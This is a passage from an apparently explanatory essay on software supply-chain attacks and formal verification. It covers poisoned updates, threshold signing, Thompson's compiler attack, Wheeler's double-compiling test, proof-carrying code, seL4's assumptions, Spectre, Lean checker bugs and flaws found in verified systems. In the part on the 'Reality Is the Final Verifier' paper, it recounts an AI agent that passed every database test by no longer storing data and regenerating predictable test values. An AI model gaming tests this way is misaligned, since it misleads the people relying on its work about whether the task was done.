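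A more recent attack targeted the distribution of updates. On November 2, 2026, someone uploaded fake updates to the storage from which cPGuard, a security product for web servers, delivers its software. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that about 2,950 customers' servers installed them over more than 70 minutes and ran them with full privileges. The updates collected password hashes and access keys and left a hidden way back in. OPSShield, the company behind cPGuard, doesn't yet know how the attacker obtained the key to the storage. If the servers had also required a signature made with a key kept elsewhere, the attacker would have had to steal that key too.

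The cPGuard attacker had registered as a customer and installed a free trial to study the product. The first fake update came about ten hours after the first probe. OPSShield takes this speed as a sign that the attacker used AI tools, which is plausible, but speed alone is weak evidence.

A malicious update can also prevent repair. In January 2026 attackers used an update server for eScan, an antivirus program, to distribute malware for about two hours. The malware blocked further updates, so eScan's maker could not repair infected machines automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware* says the attackers allegedly signed the malware with a compromised eScan certificate. But the security firm Kaspersky called one malicious file's signature fake and invalid, according to The Hacker News' *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver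 Multi-Stage Malware* (2026). If Kaspersky is right, a strict signature check would have rejected that file.

An owner who waited a day before installing each update would probably have escaped the attacks on cPGuard and eScan, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which intruders were inserting by February 2020 and nobody exposed until late that year. Waiting works only if other customers install the update first and notice the problem, and it gives attackers an extra day to exploit any flaw the update repairs.

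### Requiring several keys

Threshold signing makes a stolen key less useful. The weighbridge accepts an update only if at least *t* of *n* authorized keys have signed it. Suppose the maker gives keys to five people and requires three signatures, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. There are ten ways to steal exactly three keys, five ways to steal exactly four, and one way to steal all five. The chance of stealing enough keys is

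10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. With a single key it would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

Requiring all five signatures would further reduce the risk of forgery, but losing any one key would then block all updates, including urgent repairs. The table also assumes a 5% chance of losing each key.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the maker can't sign |
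|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures assume that each key is compromised independently of the others. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are no more secure than a single key. They also recommend generating keys with different software libraries, since a flaw in one library could make all the keys it generates easy to guess.

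The benefit of threshold signing disappears if one build server supplies all five signers and they sign whatever it produces. An attacker who captures that server can get malicious code signed without stealing any keys. If the chance of capture is 5%, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99884), or about 5.1%, slightly more than with a single key on a secure server. TUF doesn't address this problem, because Samuel and colleagues assume that the supplier's internal processes are secure. Threshold signing would not have helped SolarWinds if all its signers had relied on the corrupted build.

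The rule for accepting updates also needs protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that require a set number of signatures from different parties before accepting an update, with different requirements for different types of update. It notes that an update could change how the device accepts later ones. An attacker who got one such update through could, for example, reduce the requirement from three signatures to one.

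A supplier may also sign a malicious update under pressure from a government or a criminal, and send it to only a few customers so that nobody else sees it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that independent witnesses also sign every update and that customers' machines check for these signatures. The supplier then can't target one customer in secret, which makes prompt detection likely, but the witnesses' signatures don't establish that the code is harmless.

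### Rebuilding the program independently

If the five signers each compile the source themselves, an attacker who captures one build server can no longer deceive all of them. To compare results, they need a reproducible build, a process that produces the same executable, bit for bit, from the same source, tools and settings. Each signer hashes their own executable and signs only if the hash matches the others'.

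Independent builders could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor by compiling the stored source, which was clean, and comparing the result with the distributed program, provided they used computers that the intruders hadn't reached. The XZ backdoor would have been harder to expose this way, because everyone who built the program from the release archive in the same way would have obtained the same malicious result. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain legitimate files that the repository lacks.

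Reproducing a build can be difficult. Some compilers insert the current time into the executable. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that rebuilding a compiler often fails to produce the original because organizations haven't recorded everything that went into the original build. A careful supplier can fix these problems, though the work is tedious.

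All five signers might still use the same compiler. If that compiler adds malicious code, their executables will match perfectly.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this danger famous in a 1984 lecture. An Air Force evaluation of Multics, an earlier operating system, had described it in 1974. The attack is possible because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the existing version to compile the next one.

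1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognizes the login program and adds a secret password to it.
2. The attacker makes a further change, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source and inserts both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both changes from the source.

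The source is now clean, but the compiler in use still contains both changes and inserts them into any new compiler built from that source. Reviewers can read every line of source for the login program and the compiler without finding the password. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson suggests that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting statements about the code.

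If the compiler's source changes enough, the attack's hidden code may no longer recognize it, and the next version will be clean. Wheeler points out that an attacker can reduce this risk by including several ways of recognizing the same program. He also mentions a real virus, discovered in 2009, that modified Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they compiled.

### Wheeler's test

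Wheeler's diverse double-compiling detects a corrupted compiler by using a second compiler with a different origin. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's executable, *s* its published source and *T* the second compiler. In the simplest case, *A*'s suppliers say they produced it by compiling *s* with an earlier copy of *A*.

1. The tester compiles *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*.
2. The tester compiles *s* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
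3. The tester compares *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* will almost certainly differ from *A*, because *T* translates source code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they follow the same instructions and should produce the same output. In Wheeler's analogy, two compilers may turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different executables, but both executables print 4. Here, the output is the compiler itself. If *A* contains hidden code that *T* doesn't insert, *C* will lack that code and the comparison will fail.

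Wheeler proves that if *C* = *A*, then *A* does exactly what *s* specifies. A program generated the proof and another program checked it. The proof makes several assumptions:

- *T* translates *s* accurately on this occasion. *T* can have bugs or even malicious code, as long as they don't affect this translation.
- The compiler that *s* describes can translate *s* accurately.
- The tester follows the procedure on computers that don't interfere with the result, and the comparison program is honest.
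- The *A* that the tester examines is the one that people actually run.

A mismatch is less informative than a match, because an innocent bug or a missing setting can also cause a mismatch. Wheeler proves that *C* must equal *A* for an honest compiler only under further conditions, including that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. He tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corruption.

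An attacker can defeat the test by making one of its assumptions false. The operating system might show the tester a clean copy of *A* but run a corrupted one. The tester can counter some versions of this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer. An attacker might also corrupt *T* in the same way as *A*, but usually can't know which compiler the tester will choose. The tester can repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret until the test. *T* can be slow and primitive, so writing it is much easier than writing a commercial compiler. Wheeler observes that the test reverses attackers' usual advantage, because the attacker must corrupt many compilers and the defender has to protect only the few used in the test.

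Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because testers usually can't prove that *T* and its computer haven't been subverted. The test also requires the source code and doesn't show that the source is harmless, so a compiler with a backdoor written openly in *s* would pass. The test is harder to apply to chips, because the tester would need a reliable way to tell whether two chips are identical, and manufacturers often keep the necessary details secret. A tester who has checked the software may therefore still depend on a processor that hasn't been checked.

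### Updates that come with a proof

All these methods help establish where a program came from. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, concerns what the program does. The supplier sends the executable together with a formal proof that it obeys a policy the recipient has chosen. Necula and Lee tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic for an application.

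Suppose the grain service's policy is that its buying program must keep to its existing limits of 1,000 tonnes a day and $210 a tonne. An update would go through these steps:

1. The owner publishes the policy, *P*.
2. The supplier writes an executable, *e*, and a proof, *π*.
3. The owner's computer derives from *e* and *P* a logical statement, *V*(*e*, *P*), that can be true only if *e* obeys *P*.
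4. A checker goes through *π* line by line to see whether it proves *V*(*e*, *P*).
5. The computer installs *e* only if the proof is valid.

The supplier has to find the proof, which is harder than checking it, as the owner's computer does. The owner does not have to trust the supplier. If someone changes *e* to *e*′ during delivery, the owner's computer derives a new statement, *V*(*e*′, *P*). If *e*′ breaks the policy, that statement is false and has no valid proof. The check also protects against a corrupted compiler, because the proof is about the executable rather than the source.

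With a signature, the owner trusts the supplier to be honest and competent, and to have protected its key and build server. A proof requires the owner to trust that the policy excludes everything harmful, and to trust the checker and the program that derives *V*(*e*, *P*). Both programs rely on a description of how the processor behaves, and an error in either program could let a harmful update through. The policy, the programs and the description can be much smaller than the software being checked, and the owner can examine them before any update arrives. The owner could use Wheeler's method to test the compiler that built the checker.

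The policy is the harder part to get right. A malicious update could obey the example policy and still buy the maximum from the attacker every day at the highest permitted price. The owner would lose as much as if a rival controlled every word the agent reads. Another update could obey the policy by never buying anything, since the policy doesn't require any actions. A third could send the owner's plans to a competitor, because the policy doesn't mention secrecy. The owner can add rules to prevent each of these, but a rule such as "buy grain when it is a good bargain" is hard to state precisely, and a richer policy requires longer and more difficult proofs. A highly capable AI system could do much of the work of finding proofs, and the checker would not rely on that system being trustworthy, but the owner would still have to decide what the policy should say.

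A proof also can't authorize every change the owner needs. When wheat rises above $210, the owner has to raise the limit, and a program that pays more breaks the old policy. Someone must approve the new policy on other grounds, so the grain service still needs signatures, or a visit from a person it recognizes. Such changes should be much rarer than ordinary updates, so they can be slower. For example, the service could automatically install a program with a valid proof, but require four of five signatures and a day's delay before anyone changes the policy or the checker.

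## What a security proof covers and what it assumes

An owner who accepts updates with proofs depends on a policy, a checker and a description of the processor. Every other security proof has similar dependencies, because the statement it establishes is conditional:

*E* ⇒ (*P* ⊨ *S*).

Here *P* is a program, *S* is its specification, *E* is the list of assumptions about the environment, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the environment meets *E*, every run of *P* meets *S*. For the grain service, *P* might be the payment program and *S* the rule that no payment leaves without a signed contract. *E* would include the condition that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

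The statement is about a mathematical model, and the computer at the grain depot may differ from it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three meanings of "secure": a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out in some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks by someone with specified powers. Proofs suit the third meaning, but many non-experts take "secure" in the second sense. In February 2018 a Google search returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, alongside words such as "invulnerable" or "bug free". The project explained on its own website that the proofs do not guarantee this.

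Suppose a proof checker has accepted the theorem about the payment program, and an attacker steals money anyway. There are only three possibilities:

- *S* held throughout, so the theft was a harm that *S* doesn't exclude.
- *S* failed and so did *E*, so the theorem didn't apply.
- *S* failed although *E* held, so the theorem is false and the checker accepted a faulty proof.

Specifications omit harms that their writers don't think of. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) mentions an Android cropping tool that marked part of a picture as removed but left it in the file. Anyone who received a photograph of a credit card with the number cropped out could recover the number. A proof that the tool displayed only the chosen part would have been correct but would not have ruled out this leak. The developers of seL4 warn that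 proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Understanding the statement also takes skill. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

An assumption can fail because the hardware misbehaves. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighboring row, which breaks the assumption that memory cells change only when a program writes to them. An assumption can also fail because an attacker has no reason to respect it. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, explain that a routine may have a precondition that its caller must check. If the caller doesn't, the proof guarantees nothing about the result, and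 the routine may crash. For example, a payment routine that requires a positive amount is safe inside a program that always checks the amount. At a trust boundary, strangers choose the amount, so *E* should contain no conditions on what they send.

The assumptions may even contradict each other. If they do, no environment satisfies *E*, and the theorem holds for any *P* and *S*. Jaeger and Hardin give an example in which a specification requires a number to equal both 0 and 1, yet most tools for the method they use would report it as "100% proven". They imagine a malicious developer who notices such a contradiction and uses it to prove whatever the customer wants. If the grain service's description of its own processor were contradictory, a hostile supplier could prove any update safe. The owner can rule this out by giving one example, even an artificial one, that satisfies all the assumptions.

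### Errors in proof checkers

Two errors disclosed in 2026 show how a checker can accept a false theorem. Both were in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean has a kernel, a core program that checks every proof. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

On July 28, Lean (2026) released a repair for an error that Ramana Kumar had found in this kernel. The kernel handled one unusual kind of data type incompletely, which left part of a definition unchecked. A malicious program could use the gap to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from "False", so the attacker could then prove anything. The exploit worked even with comparator, a tool for validating proofs from untrusted sources.

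An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this error, but it had a different one, which its developers had only recently fixed. Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both errors, so before the repairs both checkers would have accepted a false theorem. Wheeler's advice about compilers may help here. An attacker can test a false proof in advance against public checkers, but not against one that the owner has written privately.

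The September error was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts text starting at a given position. When the position is extremely large, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled version returns the entire original. The security firm used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. The proof depends on an option that makes Lean trust its compiler. Lean lists this option among the proof's axioms, so a recipient who reads the list can reject the proof.

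Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the September error about three hours after the report, and the rest within five days. Neither error casts much doubt on proofs written in good faith, because someone trying to write a correct proof is unlikely to hit such a gap by accident. The danger is greater for a service that accepts proofs from untrusted suppliers. Even there, the problem is more manageable than most in security, because the rules of logic don't change, a checker can be small, and several teams can write one independently. The seL4 developers use a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, whose design keeps the trusted code small, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. They advise anyone who worries about the proofs to worry about the assumptions instead.

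### The published assumptions of seL4

The kernel of an operating system runs with full privileges and controls every other program. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves most services to ordinary programs. Böhme gives its size as 8,700 lines of code and the size of its proof as 200,000 lines. The developers have proved that the executable does what its specification describes and nothing more, that programs can't change data without permission (integrity), and that they can't read data without permission (confidentiality). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions:

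| Assumption | What the proof takes as given |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines in the processor's own language, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it. |
| Hardware management | The assembly code correctly manages the caches and the processor's table of recent memory addresses. |
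| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state. |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally. |
| Direct memory access | No device writes to memory without going through the processor, or any device that does so behaves properly. |
| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. |

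The virtual memory entry is unusual because the developers proved the necessary conditions, but the proof assistant can't check whether they left one out. Users have to trust the developers' judgment that none is missing.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one about direct memory access is the most exposed to outsiders. A network card often copies incoming packets straight into memory to save the processor's time. If its driver, the program that controls it, gives it the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel. The developers therefore say that the kernel's proof applies to the whole machine only if the drivers of such devices are also verified.

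The confidentiality proof also requires the owner to switch off device interrupts, the signals devices send to get the processor to respond, and make drivers poll their devices instead. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users. It also shows how brittle a proof can be. An owner who only wants to keep programs out of each other's memory, and doesn't care what they learn from interrupts, might leave interrupts on, and then the theorem doesn't apply at all. A weaker theorem that suits this owner may well be true, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

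They sort assumptions by who can make them true. The owner controls some, such as whether interrupts are off. Others concern the attacker's abilities, and here they see a moral hazard, because researchers can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker. A third group covers supposed facts about the world, such as that hardware meets its specification, which neither the owner nor the researcher can make true.

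### How Spectre defeated confidentiality

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits speculative execution, a feature of modern processors. While a processor waits for data, it predicts what the program will do next and continues on that basis. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

Suppose the grain service has a table *a* of 20 product codes, and a secret number is stored in memory where *a*[500] would be if the table were that long. A program receives a number *i* from a customer, checks that *i* < 20, reads *a*[*i*], and uses the result to choose an entry in a second table, *b*. The attacker's program runs on the same machine and is allowed to read *b* but not *a*.

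1. The attacker repeatedly sends valid values of *i*, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends *i* = 500. While the processor waits for the length of the table to arrive from memory, it proceeds as if the check had succeeded.
3. It reads the secret number, say 7, and fetches entry 7 of *b* into the cache, a small and very fast memory.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the results, so the registers and main memory contain no trace of the secret.
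5. The attacker's program reads each entry of *b* and measures how long it takes. Entry 7 arrives fastest because it is still in the cache, so the secret is 7.

seL4's confidentiality theorem concerns what one program can learn from storage that the model includes. Nothing in the five steps contradicts it, since the leak occurs through timing. What failed is the last assumption in the table, that the model includes every route for information. The developers of seL4 say outright that this assumption is false of real machines. They add that it doesn't affect the proofs of functional correctness or integrity, so Spectre leaves intact the guarantee that a supplier's program can't change a payment.

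Spectre leaks the owner's secret whether we call it a false assumption or a gap in the specification, and the choice of label depends partly on how *S* and *E* are written. If *S* forbids leaks through registers and memory only, *S* held but was too narrow. If *S* forbids every leak and *E* assumes that registers and memory are the only routes, *E* was false.

Spectre revealed that a processor's predictions could expose data which the program, as written, never reads. Böhme presents it as an "unknown unknown", a requirement that nobody recognized until an attacker could exploit its absence. That description fits the mechanism, which was a surprise, but the category of attack was already known, since the researchers who proved confidentiality had said that they were leaving out timing.

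The obvious fix is to require that nothing observable, including time, depends on a secret. Böhme points out that this requirement is hard to state precisely. A rule against predicted branches that depend on secrets addresses Spectre, and the related Meltdown attack needs another rule about the cache, but processors contain many other optimizations and will gain more. Researchers have begun to write contracts that specify what a processor may leak, so that proofs about software can rely on definite assumptions. Someone must then show that the processor satisfies the contract.

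### The sceptical case

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, base their objection on a distinction from the philosophy of science. Deductive statements follow with certainty from axioms, but by themselves they contain no information about the world. Inductive statements generalize from observation and can always be overturned by a new one. No measurement could refute Pythagoras's theorem, and for the same reason a surveyor can't use the theorem alone to determine whether a particular field has a right-angled corner. The claim that *P* satisfies *S* under *E* is deductive, but the claim that the grain depot's computer satisfies *E* is inductive. A conclusion that depends on an uncertain premise is itself uncertain, so Herley and van Oorschot see "no possibility whatsoever of proving rigorously" that a real system is invulnerable.

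One example is SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, but others then found an attack. The proof's model left out differences in how real programs report errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch the responses, and gradually extract information.

The distinction is correct, but it applies equally to bridges and medicines. It rules out certainty about any real object without making a flaw in a particular computer more likely.

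Böhme goes further and argues that "we must assume that exploitable security flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system". He supports this with nine challenges:

| Challenge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody has thought of a necessary requirement. | the cropped photographs |
| Operationalization | The precise rule is narrower than the goal. | a list of forbidden system calls that omits a dangerous one |
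| Assumptions | A condition of the argument is false. | a quantum computer that breaks RSA encryption |
| Abstractions | The attack works below the level of the model. | compiler optimizations that keep a program's results but leak its secrets |
| Non-universal claims | Tests cover only some runs. | a one-line error that years of automated testing missed |
| Fundamental limits | No algorithm answers every security question about every program. | Rice's theorem |
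| Infinite regress of trust | Every check depends on something unchecked. | Thompson's compiler |
| Competing points of view | Other people want speed, low cost or convenience. | a browser optimization involved in half of observed Chrome exploits |
| Incentives | A system seems secure until someone has a reason to attack it. | low-value targets |

Several of these don't count against a finished proof. A proof covers all runs of the model, so the weakness of testing doesn't affect it. The seL4 developers found a proof about one particular program despite Rice's theorem. Haste, cost and lack of scrutiny explain why people build insecure systems, but a defender with enough skill and motivation could overcome them. That leaves unknown requirements, imprecise rules, false assumptions, attacks below the model and the regress of trust, which are all versions of the three possibilities at the start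 of this section.

Böhme compares security methods to fishing nets and says that "for every net, there will always be a fish that slips through". Even if that is true, his conclusion doesn't follow, because every method could miss a flaw in some system while many systems have no flaws. The depot's gate lamp, for example, has none under its policy. Assuming that a large system has a flaw is prudent, much like Geer's assumption that offense has the advantage, but the nine challenges don't prove that it has one.

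Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, are more exact about what proof can and can't do. They separate three gaps:

- The evaluation gap exists when a check accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in some situation the model allows. A sound proof closes it.
- The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible want and what they have written down.
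- The model gap is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one.

In one example, someone asked an AI agent to speed up a database. The agent's program was six times faster and passed every test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users give it (a requirement gap), and real data, unlike the test values, isn't predictable (a model gap).

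Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see a program do something else. Any formal description of the real environment is itself a model, so adding detail extends the model but doesn't show that it includes everything important. The environment also keeps changing, partly because adversaries adapt.

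They allow an exception for small, bounded problems. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers between 0 and 255, so it has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs. If users need only the correct sum, the requirement and the model of the circuit's logic are both complete. Each further concern, such as timing or behavior in the heat, must be added to both and may introduce new gaps. The grain service resembles the adder when it checks the format of an order, but not when it decides whether an offer is a good bargain.

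As with the four premises, a defender's lack of certainty doesn't show that an attacker can get in.

### The reply

Defenders of verification accept that proofs are conditional, but argue that relying on those conditions is much better than relying on an unverified kernel. An attacker could look for a mistake anywhere in an unverified kernel, whereas the proof reduces the code that must be trusted to about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code, which people can review by hand. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, on the list of assumptions: "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." Herley and van Oorschot agree that a formal guarantee is valuable because it focuses doubt on its assumptions.

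Every other kind of assurance also depends on assumptions. A developer who fuzzes a program and finds no memory errors can conclude that users are safe only by assuming that the program will never reach a state it didn't reach in the tests. Murray and van Oorschot consider that assumption almost certainly false for any non-trivial program. A proof's assumption that the processor adds correctly is much more likely to hold.

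The list of assumptions can also get shorter. Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler was correct. On several types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that seL4's executable matches its source, so even a compiler corrupted by Thompson's method couldn't add a hidden change undetected. The developers have proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification, and other groups have verified assembly code and cache management. According to the developers, every specific assumption on the list can in principle be removed. The proof would still depend on some basic claims about physics, which only measurement can support.

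An assumption helps an attacker only if three conditions hold: it is false of the actual machine or the attacker can make it false, the attacker can exploit the failure through the available entry points, and the result breaks the security policy. Many failures don't meet all three. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, but nobody can aim one at the payment program. The boot code finishes before the first message arrives, so an error there helps an outsider only if it leaves the kernel in a bad state that later messages can exploit. Rowhammer and Spectre usually require the attacker to run a program on the same machine. The grain service can refuse to run strangers' programs, but an attacker who captures its map program could then run code on the same machine.

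The weakest part of this reply is the claim that the assumptions are explicit. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, researchers completed a proof that seL4 can prevent programs from passing information to each other through storage. They warned that a channel might still exist in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads, for example if someone moved seL4 to a new type of processor and forgot to clear an extra register. Within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor for which they had verified the kernel. It used state that records whether a program has exclusive access to a memory location. The kernel never used this state, so the researchers had left it out of their model, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs.

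The researchers had stated the general limitation but didn't know they were relying on it. Other assumptions are buried in the models themselves. Murray and van Oorschot examine a model of an ARM processor, about 7,000 lines long, that was used in a different proof. ARM's manual leaves the results of some instructions unspecified. The model treats each of these results as an unknown but fixed value, but on a real chip it may change from moment to moment. Murray and van Oorschot think this discrepancy is probably harmless, but finding it took a careful reading of the model.

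Changing a system to make a proof possible can introduce new weaknesses. seL4's developers added a special scheduler, which decides when each program runs, so that they could prove seL4 had no storage channels. They noted that the scheduler might create timing channels, which the proof would not cover.

As a remedy, Böhme proposes meta verification, which treats a proof as one stage in a cycle. The defender proves the system secure and then attacks the real machine. If an attack succeeds, the defender finds out which assumption, requirement or part of the model allowed it, corrects that, repairs the system and proves it secure again. Researchers followed this pattern after Lyons's discovery. They used proof on a detailed model of the ARM processor, which others had tested against real chips, to look for further state that the kernel should clear. Krentsel and colleagues suggest a similar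 cycle and also recommend programs that monitor important assumptions while the system runs, so that the owner can stop the system or limit its activity when an assumption fails.

Such a cycle ends when the defender can't find another attack, but how strongly that suggests the system is secure depends on how hard the defender looked. If the attacker and defender were both highly capable AI systems, they would search the same hardware for undocumented behavior. Böhme cites a researcher who did this with a tool that systematically searched for the instructions x86 processors actually execute, and found some that nobody had documented. The attacker needs to find only one usable discrepancy, but the defender can choose the hardware and keep outsiders' programs off it. For example, it could choose a processor that never executes instructions speculatively, which would be slower but immune to Spectre.

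### Truism, practical limit or reason for pessimism

As a matter of logic, a proof is only as good as its assumptions, but so is every argument with premises. Dependence on assumptions is a stronger objection to testing, whose assumptions are usually worse.

This is also a practical limit for systems like the grain service. The owner can't prove that a processor designed and built by another firm matches its description, or that the list of requirements is complete. More capable provers would shorten the list of assumptions about software but wouldn't remove this dependence on measurement and judgment. The limit affects some properties much more than others. Integrity on seL4 depends on a few hundred lines of assembly, the boot code, well-behaved devices and hardware that stores and calculates correctly. Confidentiality also depends on the assumption that there are no unmodelled leaks, which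 the kernel's developers say is false.

To justify pessimism, one would have to establish the much stronger claim that every useful system relies on some false assumption that an outsider can exploit to cause serious damage. Neither the philosophical distinction nor the impossibility of certifying a model establishes that. Whether a memory chip flips bits under attack, or a network card can overwrite the kernel, depends on the particular device, and the answer may be no.

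## What was found when verified systems were attacked

The answer varies by device, so the best evidence comes from people who have tried to break particular verified systems. They found flaws in every system described below, but nearly all were outside the part the proof covered.

### Bugs beside the verified code

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive a crash, but the protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that their code carries out such protocols correctly. The researchers read the code and tested running servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned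 spurious errors. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs known from unverified systems.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports a search of more than eight months that found no errors in the protocols but 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

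One of Verdi's shim bugs is a clear example of a LangSec problem. Verdi's messages used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but the program that wrote them did not distinguish these separators from the same characters in a client's text. If a client requested a key whose name contained a line break and another command, the server carried out both commands. It then sent two replies to what the client had counted as one request, so the client matched every later reply to the wrong request. In the team's test, a request for the first key returned the value of the second.

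Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose packets or deliver them twice. A duplicated packet could overwrite a new value with an old one. The assumption was false as soon as the developers chose UDP, and anyone who controls part of the network can duplicate packets on purpose.

Another bug appeared while verified code was running. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server collected the missing entries with a function that called itself once for each entry. The leading server ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. The proof established that the function returns the right list but didn't cover its memory use.

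The errors in specifications and tools did not crash the verified systems, but they weakened the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues switched off IronFleet's protection against carrying out the same request twice by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this protection. The owner of the grain service would probably want it included, since without it a payment could be made twice. IronFleet's build tool also reported any program as verified, even one that asserted "false", whenever the prover crashed. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because someone had packaged it with incompatible libraries. None of these errors was in the logical core of the tools, unlike the Lean kernel error of July 2026.

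Compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues report that Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers in 2011 and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), at least some of the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code, and none were in its verified optimization passes.

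The main subject of that post is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its theorems concerns any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

In April 2026 the post's author had another AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, attack the program over a weekend. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two flaws nearby:

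- **The archive parser**, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP file states the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes crashed the program.
- **The Lean runtime**, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, it reserved *n* + 24, but 64-bit numbers start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and could write far more than that into them. Every version of Lean 4 had this flaw, and a repair was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

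The theorem above covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any bytes. The absence of memory errors may therefore be due as much to the Lean language as to the proofs, and the attacking agent attributed it to Lean's type system. An untrusted file also reaches unverified code first, because the program parses the archive's header before it decompresses anything.

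### Processors that differ from their models

Sancus and VRASED are security designs for the small processors in sensors, cars and medical devices. Sancus provides enclaves, regions of memory whose code and data the rest of the machine can't read or change. VRASED lets a device's owner check remotely what software it contains. The grain service could use either in its silo gauges.

An enclave can leak secrets through interrupts. A processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so an attacker who interrupts an enclave can measure how long that instruction took and may learn which branch of the program it belongs to. In 2020 researchers added delays to Sancus to hide these differences and published a proof that they work. Let *T*(*s*) be an enclave program with secret *s*, let *A* be the attackers who can't use interrupts, and let *A*′ be those who can. The theorem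 implies that for any two secrets *s*₀ and *s*₁,

*A*[*T*(*s*₀)] ≡ *A*[*T*(*s*₁)] ⇒ *A*′[*T*(*s*₀)] ≡ *A*′[*T*(*s*₁)],

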